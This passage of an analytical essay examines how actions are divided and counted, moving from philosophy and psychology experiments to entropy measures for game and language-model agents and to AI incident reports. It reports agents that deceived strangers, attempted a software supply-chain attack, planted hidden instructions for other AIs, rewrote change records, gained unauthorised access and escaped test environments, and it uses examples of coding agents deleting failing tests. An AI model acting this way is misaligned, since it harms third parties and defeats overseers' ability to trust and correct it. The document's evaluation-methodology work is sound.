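| The inhabitants live | 13% | 87% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001), and none of the philosophers' theories predicts it. The one-action view of Anscombe and Davidson implies "the same thing" in both stories, while Goldman's view implies "distinct" in both. The middle position also implies "distinct" in both if it treats the deaths or recoveries as parts of a larger act.

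Ulatowski concludes that no theory that applies the same rule to every case can describe how ordinary people divide actions. He also suggests that the results partly support replacing Goldman's theory with the one-action view. This suggestion is harder to accept, because most of the students seem to have answered "distinct", as Goldman's theory predicts. His percentages and test statistic fit groups of 44 and 31 students, which would mean that 44 of the 75 gave that answer.

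The students also disagreed among themselves. Two randomly chosen readers of the poisoning story would give the same answer only about 52% of the time (0.61² + 0.39²), close to the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. For the antibiotic story, the figure is 77%.

The wording may explain part of the result. Ulatowski wrote "thing" to avoid a technical distinction between acts and actions. But "the same thing as poisoning them" can also mean "just as bad as poisoning them". Some students may have been condemning Smith's indifference without any view about how many actions he performed. Asking them how many things Smith did would have made this reading less likely.

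Ulatowski also ran a preliminary study on when an action takes place. In the story, a city councillor votes in a closed session, and the public learns of his vote a week later. When the vote offended the public, participants tended to agree that he offended them when he voted (mean rating 5.0). When the vote pleased the public, the mean rating was 2.75 for the statement that he excited them when he voted. However, the statement as printed says he voted *for* the proposal, while in the story he voted against it, so participants may have rejected it because it was false. Ulatowski does not report the number of participants or the rating scale.

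Ulatowski (2012) repeated the main conclusion in a journal article. *The Identities of Action* (Ulatowski 2026) develops it into a theory in which dividing actions depends on how people evaluate the actions' consequences.

If reviewers of AI agents followed the same pattern, their tallies would make harmful acts look rarer than they are. Suppose an agent runs ten commands, five with a harmful side effect and five with a helpful one. A reviewer who treats each harmful effect as part of its command but counts each helpful effect as a separate act would list 15 acts, 5 of them harmful (33%). Counting each command as one act gives 5 out of 10 (50%).

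Surveys like this can show how people use the word "action", so Ulatowski has good reason to use them against Goldman, who said he wanted to capture our ordinary conception of an act. But they can't show how an evaluator should count actions. Ginet said his theory was less about what people already mean by "an action" than about what more precise thing they should mean when they need precision. An evaluator comparing two agents needs that precision, and has good reason to reject a rule that makes the number of actions depend on how things turned out, even if most people follow it.

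### Moral judgement and action trees

Ulatowski based his stories on a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a programme to make money. In one version, the chairman knows that the programme will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Of those who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

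Knobe later asked whether moral judgement also changes how people organise the parts of an action. He used action trees, diagrams similar to Goldman's act-trees. In these, a means lies on the path to the agent's goal and a side effect branches off. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Knobe described the standard view as a "one-way relationship" between moral and non-moral judgements. On that view, people first work out what someone did and then judge whether it was wrong.

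To test this, Knobe compared two sentences:

- "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits."
- "The chairman helped the environment in order to increase profits."

The phrase "in order to" normally introduces a goal, so both sentences seem to treat a side effect as a means. People found the first sentence more acceptable than the second. Knobe concluded that judging an effect to be bad can move it from a side branch onto the main path. A reviewer who disapproves of an effect could then describe the agent's plan differently, as well as judge it differently.

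In 2008, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed another explanation, which doesn't involve morality. He suggested that people treat a cost as something the agent accepts in order to get a benefit. If a customer has to pay an extra dollar for a large drink, it sounds natural to say that he paid the dollar in order to get the drink, although paying it isn't wrong. Harm to the environment is also a cost, and help is not, which might explain the difference between Knobe's sentences.

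In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) use act trees to explain moral judgements, the reverse of Knobe's approach. They draw a tree of how people might represent an action, then test it by asking people questions about sentences that describe the action. They applied this method in six studies, beginning with two classic moral dilemmas. Both accounts could be partly right, since people might form a first impression of what someone did, judge it, and then revise the tree.

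Both approaches depend on what people think the agent intended. In experiments with adults and preschool children, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) found that when an action has a good effect and a bad one, people assume the agent intended the good effect unless they have evidence against this. This seems to conflict with Knobe's 2003 result, but people may say someone harmed the environment *intentionally* without thinking he *intended* to harm it.

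Suppose a coding agent deletes a slow test, which speeds up the build and hides an error. A reviewer who presumes good intentions would treat the speed as the goal and the hidden error as a side effect. If the reviewer also uses von Wright's theory, in which the agent's intention determines the action, they would leave hiding the error off the list of actions. An evaluation team could limit this problem by having one person divide the transcript into actions before another judges it. This would only help if the first person couldn't easily see from the transcript how the task turned out.

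### Regrouping the same options

Psychologists have also tested whether grouping the same options differently changes people's decisions. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods and chose items from a menu. The grouping affected their decisions in each kind of task. Fox and colleagues call this effect partition dependence.

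One of their experiments used four types of candy in three bowls, so two types shared a bowl. Spreading selections evenly over the types would give each type 25% of the selections. Spreading them evenly over the bowls would give 33% to each type with its own bowl and 17% to each type that shared one. Participants appeared to spread their selections over both bowls and types.

Williams (2020) lists further examples, including snacks, hypothetical choices of wine and hypothetical gifts to charity. In *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) attribute the pattern to a bias towards dividing money, choices or belief evenly among whatever groups people have in mind.

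Fox and colleagues found that partition dependence was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart, and among those with stronger preferences. Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated the candy-bowl design in three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear partition dependence. Their results suggest that putting options in separate bowls does not reliably produce the effect, though they don't dispute that it exists.

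How people group choices over time may matter too. An older finding, called diversification bias, is that people seek more variety when choosing several items at once than when choosing them one at a time. PCI RR's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* sets out a plan to test both effects again, written before the researchers collected any data.

These effects could influence how people write rubrics. Suppose someone divides 100 points evenly among a rubric's items. With one item for leaving the tests intact and one for fixing the bug, each gets 50 points. If the first item is split into "doesn't edit the test" and "doesn't delete the test", leaving the tests intact gets about 67 points and fixing the bug gets 33, even though the writer may not have changed their mind about what matters. An experienced writer with firm views would probably be less affected.

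### Predictions about the same events

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found the same bias in judgements of probability (*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, 2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but even experts in decision analysis showed some.

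To see how this could affect evaluators, suppose a team predicts how often an agent will tamper with a failing test. Everyone really thinks the chance is 10%, but each answer ends up halfway between that belief and an even split over the listed actions:

| Actions on the form | Even split gives tampering | Predicted tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, ask, tamper | 33% | 22% |
| Fix, ask, edit, delete | 50% | 30% |
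| Fix, ask, edit, delete by any of three commands | 67% | 38% |

The even splits are the same as the random baselines for these lists, so the list that raises the baseline also raises the prediction. A team that compares the two could miss that both depend partly on how someone divided the actions.

Partition dependence is easier to criticise here than in the candy experiment, where someone who takes candy from every bowl may simply like variety. If the first action can only be one of those listed, the rules of probability require the chance of tampering to equal the chance of editing plus the chance of deleting, however many lines they take up on the form. If the predictions change with the form, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the team's values or the agent's preferences.

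A team can look for the problem by giving different forms to different forecasters and comparing the totals for tampering. To find out which form gives the best predictions, the team has to run the agent and count how often it tampers. But that form need not be the right list for a random baseline, because all three forms describe the same event and the rules of probability give no reason to prefer one.

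## Experiments on artificial agents

With a computer game, an experimenter can easily test every option from exactly the same situation, which isn't possible with a person. They save a copy of the game, press one key, restore the copy and press the next. Experiments on artificial agents can therefore measure which listed actions have the same effect and how an agent's choices change when someone rewrites the list.

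### Fifteen actions with four to eleven effects

In a preprint from September 2026, Keshari used this method on eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Every game accepts the same 15 actions. Keshari collected 400 situations per game through random play, tried all 15 actions from a copy of each situation, and let the game run for four steps after each action without further input. Keshari counted two actions as having the same effect if the screen, the reward and whether the game had ended matched throughout. Repeating an action from the same copy always gave the same result, so any difference came from the action rather than chance.

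The number of classes with distinct effects ranged from 4 in *Fruitbot* to 11 in *Starpilot*. Most of the games ignore the keys for special moves. In *Fruitbot* and *Miner*, three leftward moves all do the same thing, and so do three rightward moves.

Duplicates like these can make an agent look undecided. Suppose an agent presses each of three "left" keys with probability 0.2 and a single "right" key with probability 0.4. The entropy of its choices is 1.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Merging the left keys gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and lowers the entropy to 0.67 nats, so about half of the original entropy came from choosing among keys that do the same thing.

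In Keshari's trained agents, this share ranged from 32% to 66% across games. By the cut-offs Keshari chose, the agents looked at least partly undecided in six of the eight games. That number fell to two after merging actions with the same effect in the current situation, and to three after merging only those with the same effect in every sampled situation.

### Vote-splitting

An agent can sample its action from its probabilities or always take the most probable action. Under the second rule, the agent with three left keys goes right, because the right key has a probability of 0.4 and each left key has only 0.2, even though the left keys total 0.6. Merging the left keys into one action makes the agent go left.

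Vote-splitting might explain a strange result in *Miner*. On new levels, the trained agents scored 5.93 on average when they drew from their probabilities, but only 0.60 when they took the most probable action. Pressing keys at random scored 1.17. Keshari tested the explanation by adding up the probabilities within each class, picking the top class and then pressing the most probable key in it:

| Game | Steps on which merging changed the chosen class | Score with most probable key | Score with most probable class | Score with random keys |
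|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miner* | 38% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| *Heist* | 73% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 3.15 |
| *Coinrun* | 61% | 3.57 | 2.71 | 3.28 |

Merging often changed the agent's choice, but the average score fell in seven of the eight games, and the small rise in the eighth was not statistically significant. Vote-splitting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores. Keshari suggests, but didn't separately test, that an agent that always takes its top action may repeat a failing move indefinitely, whereas random play would eventually escape.

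The check used one partition for each game, based on situations that arose in random play, but a trained agent reaches other situations in which the same keys may have different effects. In *Starpilot*, where the agents were the most decided, merging should have made little difference, yet the average score fell from 17.89 to 14.70. The drop could be due to chance, or some of the merged actions may not have been equivalent for a trained agent.

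### The random floor

Keshari's main recommendation is to report a "random floor", the score of an agent that picks uniformly among the 15 actions, using the same levels and scoring code. Researchers usually report a generalisation gap, which is the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. After longer training on *Heist*, the agents scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, a gap of 3.94. The random floors were 3.54 on training levels and 3.15 on new ones. The agents had clearly learned something about the training levels, but on new levels Keshari couldn't distinguish them from random play, which the gap alone doesn't show.

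The random-agent floor also depends on the list of actions. In *Fruitbot*, an agent that picks uniformly among the 15 keys moves left 20% of the time, because three of the keys move it left. An agent that picks uniformly among the four classes moves left 25% of the time. The two agents could earn different scores, so "better than random" could refer to random key presses or to a random choice of effects. Keshari adds that any random agent is a low bar, and that always repeating the best single action would be a stricter comparison.

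The study has a single author and covers one training algorithm and eight of ProcGen's 16 games. Most of the agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million, and the scores might differ for better-trained agents. The counts of distinct actions are more reliable because they depend on the games, not on the agents' training. However, comparing only five steps could miss later effects.

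### Tokens, messages, tool calls and trajectories

A game-playing agent presses one key at a time, but a language model's output can be divided into units of different sizes. A token is a word or part of one. A message can contain hundreds of tokens and one or more tool calls, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in a run. For example, a coding agent's command to delete a test may be a dozen tokens long but is only one tool call.

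How varied an agent's behaviour looks depends on the unit of behaviour being measured. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) defines tool entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over its tools, and trajectory entropy, which measures how varied its complete paths are. An agent that always searches once and then runs code once has zero trajectory entropy, because its path never varies, but its tool entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two tools. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) instead measures how much the model's uncertainty changes in the stretch of text after each tool call.

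Token entropy is a poor guide to whether an agent is on the right track. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that wrong answers can come with low token entropy. How entropy varied with the number of tool calls also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. With one harness, entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call and lower in longer runs. With another, the entropy of failed runs peaked at around four calls.

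### Merging outputs by meaning

A model can express one decision in many ways, and token entropy counts the different wordings as variety. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to detect answers that a language model had made up. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if, in context, each implies the other.
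3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose we ask a coding agent five times what it will do about a failing test. It answers three times that it will delete the test and twice that it will fix the bug, wording each answer differently. If we treat the five wordings as distinct, the entropy is 1.61 nats. If we group them by meaning, it is 0.67 nats, the same as for the agent that went left with probability 0.6.

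This rule still separates answers that differ in detail. "I'll delete the test with the version-control command" implies "I'll delete the test", but not vice versa, so they go into different groups. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar effects, since two deletion commands that differ by one slash can remove different folders.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) applies similar methods to agents that operate phone apps. An agent can tap a "Send" button at many different points with the same result, so the method groups nearby taps into one decision before it calculates entropy. The researchers choose how close the taps must be, and too large a distance would merge adjacent "Send" and "Delete" buttons. Different models produced some of the same main groups, which the researchers treat as evidence for a set of decisions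 that doesn't depend on the model. The groups may match partly because every model sees the same screen, which the app's designer has already divided into buttons.

Written actions don't come already divided, as button presses do. *ARIA* (2025) grouped the actions from 1,000 bargaining games into 16 clusters. At the broadest level, these formed two groups, making offers and deciding on them. The researchers set the number 16 in advance, so it isn't evidence of how many kinds of action the agents had. *Divergent Paths* (2026) grouped the steps of each task into clusters and used an agent's path through them to predict whether it would succeed. Steps that fit no cluster went into one extra cluster, even if they had nothing else in common.

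Such methods can miss rare actions. The study of phone apps ignores scattered taps that belong to no group because they add almost nothing to the entropy. If an agent deletes a test in one run out of 1,000, that action also adds only about 0.007 nats, but an evaluator looking for misconduct may care more about that run than about the other 999.

### Forced choices between two outcomes

Some experiments change an agent's options before it chooses, instead of grouping similar outputs afterward. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes in words, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers also swapped the order of the outcomes and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference.

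They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The wording of each outcome is fixed, so relabelling can't remove a circular preference. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. These models were therefore highly consistent within this format, but they may not be consistent in another.

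Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued people's lives differently depending on their country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it ranked some countries above others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth point, GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair, and all 11 countries scored the same.

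Khan and colleagues argue that the forced format largely produced the ranking. But GPT-4o might also weakly favour some countries without showing it when it can answer neutrally, and we can't tell from the two sets of answers whether it does. We could learn more by testing whether the ranking predicts how the model treats people in tasks that don't ask it to compare countries. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would exchange for lives in another, so the two studies did not measure exactly the same thing.

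Smaller changes also affected the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's full text. These changes often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another test, models rated job applications on scales with four, five or six points. The number of points significantly affected the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions tested.

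A neutral answer can mean several things. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". A model that answers "Equal Preference" ranks two things equally, while one that answers "Depends" may have no ranking until it knows more. When asked directly about preferences, models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The study excluded neutral answers when ranking the models' values, so its rankings cover only the comparisons in which a model chose one option over the other.

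Adding a neutral option doesn't always remove a model's ranking. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different kinds of sources and tested which source they followed. With "Can't be answered" added as an option, 11 of 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before, and every ranking was transitive. Most of the models rarely chose it, so it had less opportunity to change the results than it did for GPT-4o.

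### Adding, removing and duplicating options

Some tests leave an agent few acceptable options, and some of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested cheated much less when they could call for a human. Adding such an option helps only if the model uses it when it should, so evaluators should check whether it does. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) added "none of the above" to selection problems. No model chose it when another answer was correct. When no other answer was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

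*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) asks models to choose between actions that express six moral values, offered singly, in pairs, in threes and all together, for a total of 42 menus. Varying the menu size makes it possible to test the contraction property: if a model picks the fairness action out of all six, it should also pick it in the 5 pairs and 10 sets of three that include it. In the single-action menus, the model instead chooses between acting and not acting.

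*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) comes closest to testing the red bus and blue bus example. The study used an analysis fixed in advance to examine Jev, a model that picks a label from a list. In a set of banking questions, adding an unrelated or merely similar label changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, while adding a paraphrase of a wrong answer changed it in 15%. Part of that difference may come from cases in which Jev switched from the wrong answer to its paraphrase, which would not change the meaning of its choice.

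When the researchers listed the new label last, a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, raising the odds of the correct answer against it by about 10%. The ordinary logit model predicts no change in these odds, while the nested version predicts a rise because similar options compete more closely with each other, as a red bus takes most of its passengers from the blue one.

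*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that two other models also break the logit model's rule. It then used the models' answers to two-option questions to predict their choices from long lists. The predicted probability of the correct answer was wrong by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. If language models behave similarly when they compare outcomes, utilities fitted to pairs of outcomes may not predict what a model would choose from a longer list.

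These studies used labels, and an agent with tools may behave differently. To test this, an evaluator could give a coding agent one tool for deleting a test in some runs and three equivalent tools in others. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 10% of runs with one tool. If its choices follow the ordinary logit model, the two extra tools would raise the rate to 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25%. If it decides whether to delete the test before picking a tool, the rate would stay at 10%. The evaluator could then tell whether this agent treats the tools as one option or three, without having to judge whether deletion is wrong.

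### The same tasks through different interfaces

Evaluators can also replace the whole list of actions. Many agents can use a computer either by clicking and typing in a graphical interface, as a person would, or by writing commands and code. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared the two on tasks from four competitions, using the same model, inputs and software operations. Scores out of 100 differed by at most four points, and the graphical interface did better in two of the four.

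*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) gave ten models the same visual puzzles. With ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, they solved 84 of 160 objectives. When they could also run code to generate these actions, they solved 92. The success rates were similar, but the number of actions differed greatly. On a maze puzzle with ten levels, GPT-5.6 Sol used 47 to 84 calls per level with the ordinary actions and ran out of time after solving nine. With code, it solved all ten levels in 56 calls in total.

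Suppose each of these two runs included one forbidden call. The nine levels solved without code took at least 9 × 47 = 423 calls, so the rate of misconduct would be at most 0.24% per call, compared with 1.8% in the run with code. Counting individual mouse and keyboard inputs instead of calls would bring the two agents' rates closer together, because one piece of code can send dozens of inputs. The rate per run would be the same for both agents.

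Even within a single interface, it can be unclear what counts as one action. *cua-speedrun* (2026) lists double and triple clicks as separate actions and lets an agent send several actions in one batch. Two clicks could therefore count as two actions, one double click or one batch. *CUAWright* (2026) makes running a terminal command the agent's only primary action. Picking uniformly from a list with one entry doesn't determine which command a random agent would run, so a random baseline would need some way to divide up the commands.

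### Redundant actions and the goal of a task

All of these comparisons count actions regardless of their purpose. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) divide actions by whether they help with the task. They introduce a form of memory for language agents and test it partly by counting redundant actions. An action is redundant if it reveals nothing new, causes no change relevant to the task and doesn't prepare for a later step. They judge this by what the agent could have known beforehand, so looking in an empty drawer isn't redundant if the missing object might have been there.

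They sort redundant actions into five categories:

- **Re-observation:** gathering facts the agent has already observed, such as searching a drawer again while the object is still missing.
- **Unnecessary search:** continuing to look after finding the object.
- **Unnecessary manipulation:** changing something in a way that is irrelevant to the task or harms it, such as removing an object from its correct place.
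- **Failed retry:** trying again without fixing the cause of the failure, such as pulling at a locked door without getting the key.
- **Repeated operation:** doing something that is already done, such as heating a hot object.

An action's category depends on the agent's goal as well as the action's effects. Opening another drawer after finding a bowl is unnecessary if the task is to find the bowl, but useful if the task is to list the contents of every drawer. The drawer ends up open in both cases, so a model that compares only the state of the room would put both actions in the same category.

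The categories don't quite fit the definition. Taking an object out of its correct place counts as redundant, even though it undoes some of the agent's progress and so causes a change relevant to the task. Ding and colleagues give rules for borderline cases but don't explain who or what labelled the actions, so it is hard to judge how consistently others would apply the rules.

The choice of categories can also change which agent looks better. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 16.4% of the actions of the agent with the new memory were redundant, compared with 34.1% for an earlier system called PABU. Failed retries made up 20.1% of PABU's actions and none of the new agent's. If failed retries didn't count as redundant, PABU's rate would fall to 14.0%, below the new agent's 16.4%.

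An evaluator can take the goal from the written instructions without knowing what the agent prefers. But the instructions describe what a user wants, and they can be ambiguous. For example, deleting a failing test advances the goal if that goal is only to get the tests to pass, but it is an unnecessary manipulation if the goal is to repair the program and keep its tests.

Redundancy is also different from misconduct. Suppose a coding agent gets a permission error when it tries to delete a test. Rerunning the same command would be a failed retry. Rerunning it with higher privileges addresses the cause of the error, so it wouldn't count as a failed retry, but an evaluator checking whether the agent respects its permissions would probably consider it more serious.

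## Counting actions in incident reports and usage logs

Organisations that test or sell AI agents also publish counts of what the agents did. Some count runs, some count incidents and some count tool calls, so similar behaviour can look common in one report and rare in another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access to download tools, but some used it to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

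### Nineteen cases in ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 cases of "distinct actions" beyond the scope of the test. AISI adds that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours, and it treats the whole episode as one incident.

The rate of misconduct depends on which of these units we use. Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, reports that the runs contained more than 212,000 messages, which gives a further unit:

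| What we count | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with at least one case | 2 | 7 models | 29% |
| Runs with at least one case | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| Cases | 19 | 122 runs | 16 per 100 runs |
| Cases | 19 | 212,000 messages | 9 per 100,000 messages |

The comparison between models is more stable. Claude Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, had 17 of the cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the other two, both in a single run. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5:

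| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Cases | Share of runs affected | Cases per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 6 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5's rate is about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, whether measured by the share of runs affected (7.3 times) or by cases per run (6.9 times). The two ratios are close because the average number of cases per affected run is almost the same for both models, 1.9 for Mythos 5 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

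The ratio is still uncertain, because one more affected run for GPT-5.6 Sol would have halved it. The nine affected Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and agents in later runs found and used them. Fewer runs might have gone wrong if no agent could have found what another had left.

The overall figure of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model received. If all seven had received the same number and kept the rates in the table, the figure would have been 3.4%.

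AISI examined these 122 runs because one of them set off a security alert. A batch picked because it contains misconduct will tend to have a higher rate of misconduct than a typical batch. Pignati reports that AISI has begun rescanning about 40,000 past runs. If that search found nothing more, the rate across all the runs would be about one in 4,000. But this wouldn't be a better estimate for tests with open internet access, because AISI says its other evaluations already use tighter network controls.

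### Where one case ends and the next begins

AISI's summary of the incident doesn't include a rule for separating one case from the next. According to an article on the website Hyrax, the worst run produced seven of the 19 cases. In Pignati's account, the agent in that run created at least two accounts, proposed a change to the code, sent five deceptive emails, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems and rewrote the record of its own changes. That makes at least ten steps, so AISI must have grouped some of them to count seven cases.

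The five emails to two people could count as five cases by message, two by recipient, or one as a single campaign. Grouping by purpose could merge the whole run into one case, since every step served the same plan. The philosophical dispute about whether one movement with several results is one action or many doesn't settle the count, because the agent sent the emails one after another.

If AISI had counted the worst run as a single case, Mythos 5 would have had 11 cases instead of 17, and its rate per run would have been 4.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's instead of 6.9 times. The ratio by affected runs would still have been 7.3, because that count doesn't depend on how finely a reviewer divides each run. However, it treats a run with one minor breach the same as a run with seven serious ones.

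The name of the unit can change when other people repeat a count. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* keeps AISI's wording and gives 19 actions in 10 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* also calls them "incidents", although AISI had said that they were not separate incidents. The headline of Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* calls all 19 attempted attacks, which may be too many. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's longer technical report, which describes the 19 instances of unsanctioned action as "including cases that targeted real people and organisations". This suggests that some of the 19 did not target real people or organisations.

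Someone who adds up incidents from several sources could also count this episode twice. *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes part of the same episode as one incident. The entry is dated 20 August, more than three weeks after AISI stopped the tests. The cybersecurity news site SC Media identifies the student as an outsider who appears in AISI's report and who exposed the malicious code.

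### What makes an action unsanctioned

AISI counts an action as unsanctioned if it goes beyond the scope of the test. Downloading a tool for the challenge was within scope, but deceiving a stranger was not. The number of unsanctioned actions therefore depends on a norm, even if AISI could have divided the agents' behaviour into separate actions without one.

Other norms would give other totals for the same logs:

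- **Explicit instructions.** AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. A reviewer who counted only breaches of explicit instructions on these points would count none.
- **Harm.** AISI found no real-world harm, so a count of harmful actions would also be zero on its findings. The OECD entry, whose text an AI system generated and which doesn't represent the organisation's official view, treats the attempt to introduce malicious code as a harm in itself.
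- **A website's rules.** GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. A count based on those terms would leave out deceptive emails that the agent sent through other services.

A reviewer could list every online action before applying a norm, so that readers with different norms could work out their own totals from the same list. AISI's summary gives a total only for actions outside the scope (19), so we can't calculate what share of the agents' online actions were unsanctioned. Nineteen would be 1.9% of 1,000 online actions but only about 0.02% of 100,000.

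### Anthropic's review of its own runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar behaviour and found three incidents in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The search, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 runs in which the models could have reached the internet.

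Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, because four runs of the same exercise attacked the same organisation and count as one incident. Anthropic's unit can therefore cover several runs, whereas AISI divides a single run into several units. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a different exercise and a different organisation, so grouping by either gives three. The totals would have differed if two runs of one exercise had attacked different organisations.

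The count for a single run depends on the unit used. In one of the three incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of these systems to access a security company's database. In a later assessment, Anthropic says the model published three versions of the software and numbers its tool calls up to 1,881. A report could therefore count the run as one incident, three published versions, 15 affected systems or about 1,880 tool calls.

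The assessment uses more than one total for "actions". Anthropic found three cases in which the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet, and gives this as 1.1% of all actions. Three out of 1,881 would be 0.16%. The 1.1% figure implies a total of about 270, so Anthropic presumably calculated it from only some of the tool calls.

The later assessment also shows how much a rate can depend on which records an organisation searches. Anthropic found that its first search had missed some runs with internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed:

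| Records | Number | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Second search, transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Second search, all transcripts | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The number of affected runs rose by one, but the rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 between the first row and the last. The rate fell because transcripts were added, not because the models had become safer. Most of the added transcripts probably came from settings in which an agent had little opportunity to attack anyone. Some were logs from subagents (agents started by another agent), so one run may have produced several transcripts.

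### Why the two incident reports give different rates

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* describes AISI's and Anthropic's findings together. Dividing affected runs by total runs gives 8.2% for AISI and 0.004% for Anthropic's first search, which makes AISI's rate about 1,900 times as high. The two rates measure different things, even though both use the run as the unit.

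AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in all 122 runs. Anthropic intended its environments to be closed, and it included runs in which an agent *could have* obtained access. AISI's rate is therefore closer to a rate among agents that were online, while Anthropic's also includes agents that may never have obtained access.

The two organisations also had different criteria for including a run. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to somebody else's systems. By Anthropic's criterion, perhaps one or none of AISI's 10 affected runs would count. The most likely to qualify is the worst run, in which an outsider briefly gave the agent access to an isolated environment by testing the agent's code there. By AISI's criterion, Anthropic's count would also include any run in which Claude attacked a real system and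 failed. Anthropic's second search found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", but the number of milder cases is unclear.

Both totals could also be too low. In another report, on models that cheat in its tests, AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Reports like these are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. One run is enough to show that an agent will deceive a stranger without being told to, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. Organisations also differ in what they count as one unit. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's own findings as three incidents and AISI's as one incident with a series of unauthorised actions. Counted by incident, the totals are three for Anthropic and one for AISI, rather than three and 19.

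### Tool calls as the unit for deployed agents

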